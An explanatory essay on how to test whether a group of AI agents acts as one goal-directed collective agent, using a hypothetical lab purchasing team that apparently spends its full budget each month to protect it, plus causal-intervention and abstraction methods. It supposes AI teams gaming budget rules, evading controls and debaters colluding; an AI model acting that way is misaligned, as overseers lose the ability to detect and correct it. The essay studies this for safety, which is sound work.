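# Testing whether a multi-agent AI system behaves as one coherent goal-directed agent

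## What would it mean for a group of AI systems to act as one agent?

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents, each with its own inputs and actions, that interact through messages, shared files or a shared environment. People routinely describe human groups as single agents, as when they say that a country seeks a treaty or a company tries to enter a market. Some AI safety researchers now ask when this description is correct for a group of AI agents, and what experiment could settle the question. The description is correct if an observer can predict the group's joint behaviour well by treating it as one agent pursuing a goal. Such a group is called a collective agent, and its goal need not be one that any member has.

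Many of these systems consist of language-model agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes such an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (for example, by searching the web or paying an invoice), and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. Two agents make a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows. Several running copies of one design count as separate agents because each has its own context. But *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems called multi-agent lack autonomy and social interaction.

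### A purchasing team

Suppose a laboratory hands its purchasing to three language-model agents. The planner lists what the laboratory will need this month. The buyer finds suppliers and places orders. The checker reads each order and blocks any that would take the month's spending above $10,000. The three agents share a ledger and a message channel.

After half a year, the manager notices that the team spends almost exactly $10,000 every month, whether work is busy or quiet, with a burst of orders in the last few days of the month. The laboratory sets each month's budget at whatever the team spent the month before, so the manager starts to suspect that the team is protecting its budget. No member has instructions to do this, and none shows any sign of it when the manager tests them individually.

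The question matters for safety mainly because, if a group does act as one agent, checking its members one at a time would not reveal the problem. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, worry that simpler AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of such dangers, gives the example of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters unwanted content, yet together they might steadily shift users' political views. The survey adds that techniques for finding a single agent's goals, such as inspecting a model's internal workings, might not carry over easily to goals that exist only at the group level.

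All this was speculative when the survey appeared. The survey reported no known example of collective agency among agents built on language models. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues had cited experiments on populations of such agents under the heading of emergent collective agency.

### Policies, goals and consistency

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. The buyer's policy might be to choose the cheapest supplier nine times in ten and the fastest otherwise. The joint policy is the same kind of rule for the combined actions of all the group's members. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

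An agent is goal-directed if it acts in ways that bring about a certain outcome, and acts differently when different actions would bring it about. For example, suppose the purchasing team's goal is to have as much money as possible next month, and it spends *s* this month. Under the laboratory's present rule, next month's money equals *s*, so the best choice is to spend the full $10,000. If the manager instead provides a fresh $10,000 every month and lets unspent money carry over, next month's money becomes 20,000 − *s*, and the best choice is to spend nothing. A team that is protecting its budget should cut its spending once it learns of the change, though not necessarily to zero if it also gives some weight to keeping the laboratory supplied. A team that spends out of habit will continue as before. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes the same requirement in its definition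 of agency, and argues that a system can meet it to a high degree through the interactions of members that are much simpler than the whole.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent using the best response, a game theory term for the policy that gives an agent the highest expected utility, given what everyone else is doing. Something counts as an agent with a certain utility function if it plays a best response in every circumstance. As they point out, this definition is too broad, because if a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is a best response and everything counts as an agent. Describing something this way doesn't help predict what it will do, since the description fits any behavior. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system.

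Coherence is a separate property, which an agent has if its choices fit one consistent set of preferences. If a team picks supplier A over B, B over C, and C over A under the same conditions, no utility function describes its choices. Groups are especially prone to this because majority voting can produce such a cycle even when every voter's preferences are consistent.

### The behavioural view

The definition of a collective agent given above is behavioural, so it leaves open what goes on inside the group. It descends from a method of prediction that the philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs. On Dennett's account,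 anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably across many situations really is a believer. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), a later summary of the theory, says that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards".

The intentional stance has to yield predictions that the observer did not already have, because otherwise it works on anything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. If we credit it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. Similarly, a manager who reads six months of ledgers and concludes that the team wants to spend $10,000 a month has only restated the ledgers. The prediction about the carry-over rule is a better test because it is new and could turn out to be wrong.

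A harder objection is that a good enough model of each member would make the group-level description unnecessary. Dennett considers the same objection about people. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone. Many different finger movements and vocal sounds could have placed the same order for shares, with the same effect on the market, and he argues that observers who track only particles would miss what those cases have in common. The argument applies well to AI teams. Suppose the manager rewords the members' instructions, so that they exchange quite different messages, and the team has still spent its budget by the end of the month. Describing the team as protecting its budget then captures a regularity that a message-by-message account would leave out.

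Anyone can adopt the stance of treating a group as one agent, but how well the stance predicts the group's behavior is a matter of fact, and of degree. In chess, the stance rarely predicts an opponent's exact move, but it narrows dozens of legal moves to a handful of likely ones. Groups will presumably vary in the same way, so it is often better to ask how far a team behaves as one agent than whether it does.

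### The functional view

In their 2011 book on group agency, Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent needs more than predictable behaviour. It must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by representing how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that they hold these conditions to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Their standard example is a small robot that sets fallen bottles upright. The bottles differ in size, shape, distance and direction, so the robot must somehow register these differences and adjust its movements to them.

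The conditions don't require a single body or brain. In the purchasing team, the ledger could serve as the group's representation of its finances, and a standing plan in a shared file could serve as its motivation, provided that the members' actions depend on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares the functional view with Dennett's view that being an agent just means being interpretable as one. List holds that successful interpretation is good evidence that the three conditions are met, but that meeting them is what makes something an agent.

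Some philosophers reject both accounts for groups. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports Manuel Velasquez's objection that only individual persons, who have conscious minds, literally have intentions, and that groups have them only in an "as-if" sense. This objection may well matter for questions of blame, but it matters much less here, because a group with as-if intentions could drain a budget just as effectively as one with literal intentions.

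The intentional stance and the functional view usually agree, but either can count a group as an agent when the other does not. For example, a programmer could work out what a budget-protecting team would do in each of a thousand situations and give every member a fixed table of replies. The intentional stance would predict the team perfectly in those situations, even though nothing in the team represents a budget or motivates its protection. The team would therefore pass a behavioural test limited to those situations, but it would not count as an agent on the functional view. A wider test makes this kind of disagreement less likely, because the tables have no replies for other situations. Dennett makes a related point about thermostats, which is that the more ways a device has of sensing and affecting the world, the more its behaviour constrains what its internal organisation can be.

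Moen makes the opposite case in *Redundant Group Agency*. Members who vote on connected questions often have reason to misstate their beliefs on the questions they care less about to win on the ones they care about more. The group may then adopt false beliefs. It still formally meets List and Pettit's requirements, but an observer who assumes it has the beliefs it ought to have, given the evidence, will predict its behavior badly and would do better to study the members' incentives. Moen takes this as a reason to doubt that treating groups as agents helps at all. A defender of group agency could answer that the group still acts on its recorded beliefs, false or not, so an observer who reads the record can predict its behavior. This answer has some force for AI teams, since a tester can often read their shared files.

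### Performance, coordination and shared instructions

A team can perform well without being a collective agent. For example, three good specialists who never react to one another may keep the laboratory perfectly supplied. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* stresses that having a goal is different from being able to reach it, so a collective agent can also perform badly. In addition, a performance score measures success at the task the tester chose, which may be unrelated to the goal the group is pursuing.

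Members of a group coordinate when their actions fit together, usually because each takes account of the others. List denies that coordination is enough to make the group an agent. Workers on strike coordinate, and so do villagers who join forces to provide a public good, but the individuals remain the agents. Collective agency often depends on such joint action, so people easily confuse the two. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), for instance, contrasts teams that act as integrated units with loose aggregations of agents, and holds that effective teams need both shared objectives and complementary contributions. A team could have both and still have no goal that it would keep pursuing when circumstances changed.

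A group whose members all have the same instruction may still not pursue a common goal. If a laboratory tells all three of its purchasing agents to keep costs down, the planner may cut the stock of spare parts while the buyer picks the slowest, cheapest carrier. The laboratory then runs out of parts and pays for emergency deliveries, so its total costs rise even though each agent followed the instruction. Conversely, Jørgensen and colleagues allow that a group might count as a collective agent even if its members have different objectives, and they mention buyers and sellers in a market. List also accepts that a firm or a state can be an agent despite internal disagreement, as long as observers still need to treat the whole as an agent to explain what it does.

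### Rival explanations

Six months of ledgers cannot show that the purchasing team protects its budget, because at least five other explanations fit the same figures. A convincing test has to rule them out.

- The members may be acting independently. The planner pads every list to be safe, the buyer rounds orders up to bulk quantities, and the checker passes anything below the limit. Each habit would persist whoever the other two members were, and nothing in the team responds to the size of next month's budget.
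- The members may be copies of one model and behave alike for that reason. A model that has learned from office life to spend leftover money at the end of the month will do so in all three roles. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can recur identically across every copy of a design, which has no parallel in a workforce of independently minded people. Agreement of this kind would appear even if the copies never exchanged a message.
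- One member may be directing the rest. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists excessive deference to authority among the failures of language-model groups. If the planner alone protects the budget and the others comply, there is an agent with that goal, but it is the planner.
- The members may have struck an efficient bargain. Perhaps the planner favours full shelves, the buyer large discounts and the checker a short queue, and spending everything by the end of the month suits them all. A bargain is Pareto-efficient when no member can do better without another doing worse. From outside, such a bargain can look exactly like the choice of a single agent whose goal blends the three.
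- The pattern may be chance. Dennett remarks that when astrological predictions come true, the cause is luck or a prophecy so vague that almost anything would confirm it. A tester who tries fifty candidate goals on six months of data will probably find one that fits. It has to go on to predict months that played no part in choosing it.

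## Can interventions show which parts of a system are agents?

An intervention is a change that a tester makes to one part of a system to see what else changes. For example, a manager might change a laboratory's budget rule and watch what happens to spending. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on such experiments. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

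The rock also shows why watching a system is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, counts something as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does. The rock does exactly what a water-blocking agent would do, so it might count as an agent under this definition.

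### Causal graphs and influence diagrams

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even if everything else in the graph stays fixed. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) points out that this relationship, unlike a correlation, has a direction. In the purchasing team, months with longer lists tend to have higher spending. If the lists cause the spending, shortening a list will lower that month's spending, but refusing to pay for an order will not shorten the list that led to it.

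Each variable also has a rule that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and some random noise. An intervention replaces this rule with a fixed value or a different rule.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph for decision-making that sorts variables into decisions, utilities and chance variables (everything else). An arrow into a decision shows something the agent knows when it decides. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram gives a probability for every combination of values, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains.

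*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do. One example is a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect clicks directly and also by changing the user's opinions, so the system may gain by manipulating those opinions.

Someone has to decide which variables are decisions before drawing the diagram. When it is unclear whether a team is an agent, choosing these labels in advance would assume the answer. Kenton and colleagues try to get the labels from experiments instead.

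### Mechanism variables

The method adds a second layer to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value. For an agent's decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others alone. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in every country, however high or low the country lies. Agents break this assumption because they may change their policy when they learn that another mechanism has changed. A tester can therefore look for agents by changing one mechanism and checking whether others change in response.

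Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and steps left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the iciness *p* and the cheese placement *q*.

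If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by landing on the right when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left. The probability of getting the cheese is therefore *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The table shows how this changes under the relevant interventions.

| What the tester sets | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses left | Chance if it chooses right | Best choice |
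|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 30% | 70% | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (*q* = 0.1) | 70% | 30% | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the step (*p* = 0.25) | 70% | 30% | Left |
| Cheese arrives half the time, wherever the mouse is | 50% | 50% | Either |
| Mouse always ends up on the right | 90% | 90% | Either |

The mouse has to know about these changes. In practice, a tester would keep each setting for many trials so the mouse can learn, then infer its policy from its behavior. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has finished learning, would be an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse would have no chance to adapt to it.

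### The algorithm, step by step

The tester first takes each ordered pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, and changes the first variable in the pair. If the second changes under at least one combination of settings, the tester draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables and therefore thirty ordered pairs, seven of which get an arrow. One arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, one from its position to the cheese, and one from each of the three mechanisms to its own variable. The last two run from the cheese placement and the iciness to the mouse's policy, because changing either makes the mouse go left.

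Next, the tester separates what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms "terminal" if it passes two checks.

- The policy must still respond when the variable at the start of the arrow no longer affects anything else. The iciness fails this check. If the cheese arrives half the time wherever the mouse is, its position doesn't matter, so it stops responding to the ice. The cheese placement passes, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph and there is nothing to cut.
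- The policy must stop responding when the decision no longer affects anything. The cheese placement passes this check too. If the mouse always ends up on the right, it has no reason to care where the cheese is when it chooses.

Finally, the tester labels the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. So the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, the position is a chance variable, and there is one agent.

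The mouse is an obvious agent, but the same reasoning can expose mistakes in less obvious cases. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers commonly fit such a model to past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. On this reading, the system is adapting to how it influences people, although the ordinary influence diagram doesn't show this adaptation. Their argument is a thought experiment, and they did not test it on a real recommender.

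### What the method assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent plays a best response in every situation the tester creates, which language-model agents will often fail to do. Agents must also break ties consistently, and the tester must be able to make any mechanism follow any deterministic rule. The other two assumptions are that only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms, and that each connected cluster of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the real decisions but may add false ones.

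The tester also has to choose the variables in advance, and the labels depend on this choice. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the correctness of the readings makes it the utility. None of these descriptions is wrong, so a result such as "the buyer is an agent that wants discounts" holds only relative to the chosen variables.

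Real systems also don't come with their mechanisms marked. Ryan Carey raised this problem in a comment on zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper. He argued that applying the definition requires already knowing what counts as a policy, and that it's unclear whether a spinal reflex is one. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on knowing which parts are mechanisms, but said repeated interactions suggest a natural way to identify them, since mechanisms are what carries over from one round to the next. In another reply, on the LessWrong copy of the post, he conceded that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He sees the main value as having an experiment that one could run in principle.

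Even with the variables settled, the experiment can be large, because the full procedure tests each ordered pair of variables under every setting of the others. Ten yes-or-no variables give 90 ordered pairs with 256 settings each, or 23,040 comparisons. Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which roughly matches the growth in pairs but doesn't account for the settings. More efficient methods exist for systems that meet extra conditions. A single clear response is enough to draw an arrow, so it is much easier to show that a member's policy responds to something than to show that it never would.

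The test also gives only a yes-or-no verdict. A planner that trims its lists by 1% when the budget rule changes gets the same arrow as one that halves them. With real data, small differences may be noise, so the tester must decide how big a difference has to be to count. A later section covers other measures, which give degrees of goal-directedness.

### Testing the purchasing team

The manager could try this on copies of the purchasing team in a simulated laboratory, where it is easy to repeat the same month hundreds of times. The ordinary variables might be the planner's list, the buyer's orders, the checker's approvals, the month's spending, next month's money and next month's supplies. The mechanisms of the first three variables are the members' policies, and the mechanism of next month's money is the budget rule. The manager replaces the present budget rule with the one that provides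 a fresh $10,000 and lets unspent money carry over.

The manager can announce the switch or let the members find out from the ledger. A team that keeps spending after a silent switch may not have noticed it, so it makes sense to run the announced version first. The silent version then tests whether the team can discover for itself how its actions affect its budget.

The manager needs to find out whose policy changes, because a member's actions can change even when its policy doesn't. For example, if the planner writes shorter lists, the buyer will place fewer orders under the same policy. To tell the difference, the manager can replace two members with scripts that follow their old policies and see whether the third responds to the new budget rule. Repeating this for each member shows which policies respond directly to the rule.

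If none of them does, the members are probably acting out of habit. If only the planner does, it is the one protecting the budget. If all three do, each is adapting to the budget rule, but this could be because they are copies of one model with the same learned concern for budgets.

If the planner responds to the budget rule, it may want money for its own sake or only for the supplies that money buys. To test this, the manager can tell it that a separate fund will cover all of next month's supplies. If the planner still adapts to the rule, money itself is a utility, at least relative to these variables. The manager can also tell it that this month's spending will be $6,000 whatever the lists contain. If the planner still rewrites its lists when the rule changes, it can't be doing so to affect the budget. It may just be reacting to the word "budget" in the announcement, which is a real possibility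 with language models.

Interventions can also show whose payoffs an agent cares about. Jørgensen and colleagues work through a game in which two players each choose opera or football. They get nothing if they go to different events. If they go together, player 1 gets 2 from the opera and 1 from the football, and player 2 gets the reverse. Player 1's policy depends on player 1's own payoffs and on player 2's policy, but it doesn't change when player 2's payoffs change and player 2's policy is held fixed.

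The manager could similarly offer the buyer credit for large discounts while a script keeps the buyer's behaviour constant. The planner would need to know about both. If the planner cares only about its own results, it will keep writing its lists as before. If it rewrites them to help the buyer earn the credit, it also cares about the buyer's results.

### Adapting during a run and adapting through retraining

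Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The policy is frozen after training, but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

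The two kinds of adaptation are therefore evidence of different things. Suppose the planner learned in training to pad its lists because padding kept the laboratory well supplied under the present rule. It keeps padding after the manager announces the new rule and stops only when its developers retrain it under that rule. The retraining shows that the training process favours whatever keeps the laboratory supplied, but not that the team in use would act to defend its budget. The manager would have to see the team adapt during a run to conclude that it would. Adaptation during a run is usually the more urgent concern, because such a team might also get around new controls. Everitt suggests the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves and do not just inherit their agency from whatever made them.

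Language-model agents make this distinction hard to draw. Their weights are usually fixed while they run, but what they do depends heavily on what they have read. If a member's policy is the rule that maps everything it has read to its next action, then the manager's announcement is one more input, and the policy never changes. The test works only if the manager defines the policy more narrowly, for example as the rule that turns the month's needs and prices into a list, and treats the announcement as information about a mechanism. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Roman Leventov similarly objects that agents that can reflect and plan may switch policies after a single event, so a tester can't safely assume that mechanisms stay fixed within one interaction.

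In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) connects the two timescales by first modelling the learning process and then deriving a simpler model of what the system settles into. Ånestrand argues that an agent's policy must adapt to its environment but eventually stop changing, because someone who constantly changes their mind isn't pursuing any one goal over time. Ånestrand acknowledges that a completely constant policy is a strong requirement. For the purchasing team, this suggests waiting until spending has settled under the new rule before recording anyone's policy, because the first month or two may show only confusion.

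### Several agents or one?

The algorithm groups decisions by the utilities they serve. This works well for a single agent that acts twice, since both of its decisions serve the same utility. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the algorithm wrongly identifies a human and a robot assistant as one agent when they share a utility and the robot has to infer what the human wants from the human's actions.

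The algorithm would also report three purchasing agents as a single agent with three decisions if they all wanted as much money as possible next month. But members that want the same thing can still interfere with each other. The algorithm reports members with different utilities as separate agents, even if a single goal would predict their joint behaviour very well. This happens with a common type of reinforcement learner made of two parts with different objectives.

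The number of agents the algorithm finds also depends on how finely the tester divides the system. It can find at most one decision-maker in the team if the manager records only total spending, but it can find three if the manager records lists, orders and approvals separately. In the comments on the announcement, Kenton expected that merging variables could change the number of agents but would not usually affect whether the algorithm finds any agency. Someone asking about collective agency needs to know which division is better, but the procedure provides no way to tell.

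Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for identifying agents can also miss one entirely. They describe an agent whose decision affects its own utility only because another agent adapts to its policy. The algorithm mistakes that decision for a chance variable. Something similar could happen with a checker that has the goal of a short queue and is strict only because the buyer learns to order less in response. Once a script fixes the buyer's policy, strictness no longer shortens the queue, so the checker has no reason to be strict during the experiment.

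Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) note that earlier causal definitions, including this one, do not formally cover collective agents. They keep the mechanism variables but treat a utility as a function of ordinary variables, not as a separate variable. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, separate utility variables would be awkward because they would be linked by logic, not by cause and effect. Jørgensen and colleagues also allow a game to settle in more than one way, whereas Kenton and colleagues assume a single outcome. The opera and football game has three Nash equilibria, so a pair of agents could switch from one to another without any change in what either wants.

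Their main addition is a way to check whether a model with one agent predicts the same results of interventions as a model with several. They propose using it on language-model agents, for example to test whether AI debaters that are supposed to oppose each other are colluding. They leave the full analysis to future research.

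## When can a causal model replace several agents with one?

The manager of the purchasing team could model the team as three agents, each with its own policy, or as one agent that spends money. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that the one-agent model can replace the three-agent model if both make the same predictions about interventions. The team then counts as a collective agent whose goal is the one specified in the one-agent model.

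### Two routes to the same answer

This proposal builds on causal abstraction, the relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one that predicts the same results of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate it with 99 people voting on a proposition. The campaign in favour can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every voter. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone within a group reacts to the advertisements in the same way. The simpler model keeps only each group's number of votes in favour and the winning side.

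An analyst can now predict the effect of an advertisement by running it in the detailed model and adding up the votes in each group, or by running it in the simpler model and reading off the totals. The simpler model is a good abstraction if both methods give the same probabilities, whichever advertisements run.

The comparison covers only interventions that make sense in both models. The simpler model cannot represent someone bribing the third voter, for example, so the comparison leaves that out. The details the simpler model drops must also not affect what happens next. Total spending is a fair summary of the purchasing team's orders if next month's budget depends only on the total. If the laboratory started refunding money spent on safety equipment, two months with the same total could have different consequences, and the summary would have to record safety spending separately.

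The analyst also has to decide which interventions in the two models correspond. Beckers and Halpern warn that choosing freely can hide real differences between the models. Suppose the buyer copies the planner in one team, while in another team the two ignore each other. The analyst could match "set the planner's choice" in the first team with "set both choices to the same thing" in the second. The teams then give the same results under every intervention compared, and each passes as an abstraction of the other. To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern let the summary of the variables determine how the interventions match.

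### The condition for a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this idea to models with mechanism variables, where interventions can change rules and policies and agents can respond. To compare a team with a single agent, the tester must specify three things.

- The alignment pairs up the variables of the two models. The planner's list, the buyer's orders and the checker's approvals might together correspond to the single agent's decision.
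- The value mapping, τ, turns the members' actions into the single agent's action, for example by adding up the approved orders.
- The intervention mapping, ω, turns each change to the team's mechanisms into a change to the single agent's mechanisms.

Write V for the team's ordinary variables and V′ for those of the one-agent model. The condition is that, for every intervention *y* that ω can translate,

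P(τ(V) after *y*) = P(V′ after ω(*y*)).

On the left, the tester intervenes on the team, lets the members settle, and summarises what they do. On the right, the tester translates the intervention, applies it to the single agent, and lets that agent choose. If a model can settle in more than one way, each side is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must be the same. Making no change also counts as an intervention, so the single-agent model has to predict the team's ordinary behaviour too.

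Suppose the agent in the one-agent model of the purchasing team aims to have as much money as possible next month. The manager tries four budget rules, which ω carries over unchanged. The team can spend any amount *s* up to $10,000 this month.

| Budget rule | Next month's money | What the single agent would spend |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | *s* | $10,000 |
| Fresh $10,000, and unspent money carries over | 20,000 − *s* | Nothing |
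| Penalty for missing a $6,000 target | 10,000 minus the gap between *s* and 6,000 | $6,000 |
| Fixed budget | 10,000 | Any amount |

The team meets the condition under the first three rules if its total spending settles at the amounts shown. Under the fixed budget, the goal doesn't predict any particular amount, so the team's spending isn't evidence for that goal.

No real team will match exactly, so testers need a measure of how far apart the two routes end up. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) averages the mismatch over all the interventions, weighting each equally. This average can be misleading if one intervention matters much more than the rest. For example, a team might match the single agent on 99 harmless changes but behave differently when the manager tries to cut the budget. It therefore makes sense to report the worst mismatch as well.

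The condition also leaves out some experiments a tester would care about. The single agent's policy corresponds to all three members' policies together, so ω only maps interventions that set all three. Replacing only the buyer with a script, for example, has no counterpart in the one-agent model. A team could therefore meet the condition and still stop behaving coherently when it loses a member, which a later section discusses.

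### Why a shared goal is not enough

Members who want exactly the same thing can still fail to meet the condition. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, without randomising. Each agent gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

Suppose each agent plays a best response to the other. If the other agent chooses 1, choosing 1 earns 2 and choosing 0 earns nothing, so both choosing 1 is a Nash equilibrium. If the other agent chooses 0, choosing 0 earns 1 and choosing 1 earns nothing, so both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium. A single agent controlling both choices would compare all four combinations and always pick 1 for both. The two-agent model has two solutions and the one-agent model has one, so the condition fails.

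The planner and the buyer could get stuck like this with an out-of-date supplier catalogue. Both would be better off if they switched to the new one, but if only the planner switches, the buyer can't match its lists to any product. To find out whether such a pair acts as one agent, a tester would learn more by starting both members on the worse outcome and seeing whether they ever leave it than by watching them settle on the better outcome a hundred times.

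The result changes if the agents use what Jørgensen and colleagues call "first-mover rationality", where each agent chooses as if the others will then respond to its choice. Such an agent expects the other to answer 0 with 0, which earns 1, and 1 with 1, which earns 2. Both agents therefore choose 1. This is the only solution, and the pair now meets the condition, provided each agent is right about what the other wants.

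This result is somewhat fragile. If both matching outcomes paid 2, first movers would have no reason to prefer either, and one might pick 0 while the other picked 1. A single agent would never do that, so the pair also needs a common way of breaking ties. First movers can also do worse than best responders. If a tester fixes one agent's choice at 0 without telling the other, a first mover still chooses 1 and earns nothing, whereas a best responder switches to 0 and earns 1. The condition does not cover this weakness because the one-agent model has no equivalent to fixing one member's choice.

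Which kind of reasoning to assume for AI systems is an open question. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters. Copies of one language model might well break ties the same way, which would help them coordinate without communicating.

### A collective agent with a goal that no member has

An actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, can pursue reward as a whole even though neither of its two parts does. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on how accurate that prediction is. The actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and its utility is the prediction itself.

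Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with noticing that a reasonable-looking two-agent influence diagram of an actor-critic learner implies the learner isn't trying to affect the reward, although in practice it is. They drew a coarser diagram with one agent that seeks reward, and said that both diagrams were accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument by proving that the one-agent model is an abstraction of the two-agent model.

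Their version has two actions and two states. Suppose action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.9. A reward follows with probability 0.6 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad state. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 for action 0 and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If a tester swaps the two reward probabilities, the accurate predictions become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would do the same in both cases, and the proof shows this for any probabilities.

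The proof requires the critic's predictions to be accurate for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take, but the critic's utility only penalises errors about the action taken. For example, the critic might correctly predict 0.20 for action 0 but predict 0 for action 1, which is far too low. The actor then takes action 0, and the critic is not penalised for its error about action 1. Both are playing a best response, yet together they miss most of the available reward. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by building accurate predictions for both actions into the model. In practice, a learner has to try actions that look bad before its critic can predict their rewards accurately, so an actor-critic system that has explored very little may not behave like a single agent seeking reward.

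### Utility functions that fit anything

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every policy a best response (see the first section). Any collection of agents, however disorganised, therefore qualifies as a collective agent with that utility function. This problem matters even more for groups than for single agents, because someone looking for a collective agent usually has to guess its goal.

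Goals that are less obviously empty cause the same problem. A purchasing team that spends $10,000 a month out of habit is playing a best response if its goal is to spend exactly $10,000 a month. That goal fits every observation and implies that no budget rule would change the team's spending. The team still isn't what Jørgensen and colleagues call a non-trivial agent, because its policy never changes.

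Requiring a change of policy excludes systems that never respond, but not those that respond for no reason. Suppose the team spends more whenever the laboratory moves its monthly meeting to a Tuesday, and nothing else about the team's behaviour makes sense. The team still formally counts as a non-trivial agent, because its policy changes and every policy is a best response to a constant utility function. The tester should therefore name a goal in advance that would be hard to satisfy by accident. "Have as much money as possible next month" is a good candidate because it requires a different amount of spending under each of the first three budget rules in the table. The next section describes a way to score how much such a goal improves predictions.

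### When the members' policies never change

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first result for ruling out collective agency without guessing any goals (Proposition 16). If the members' policies stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the system, the group isn't a non-trivial agent. This fits Kenton and colleagues' view that a frozen policy doesn't make something an agent, and extends it to groups.

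The result also requires the one-agent model to be a "strong" abstraction, which means that every setting of its mechanisms corresponds to something the tester could do to the real system. The summary of what the agent sees when it decides must also keep different situations distinct.

The proof starts with any two settings of the single agent's surroundings. Because the abstraction is strong, the tester can create both in the real system. The members follow the same policies in both settings, so they act with the same probabilities in any given situation. Because the summary keeps every situation distinct, the summarised behaviour is also the same. The one-agent model must match this behaviour, so its agent follows the same policy in both settings.

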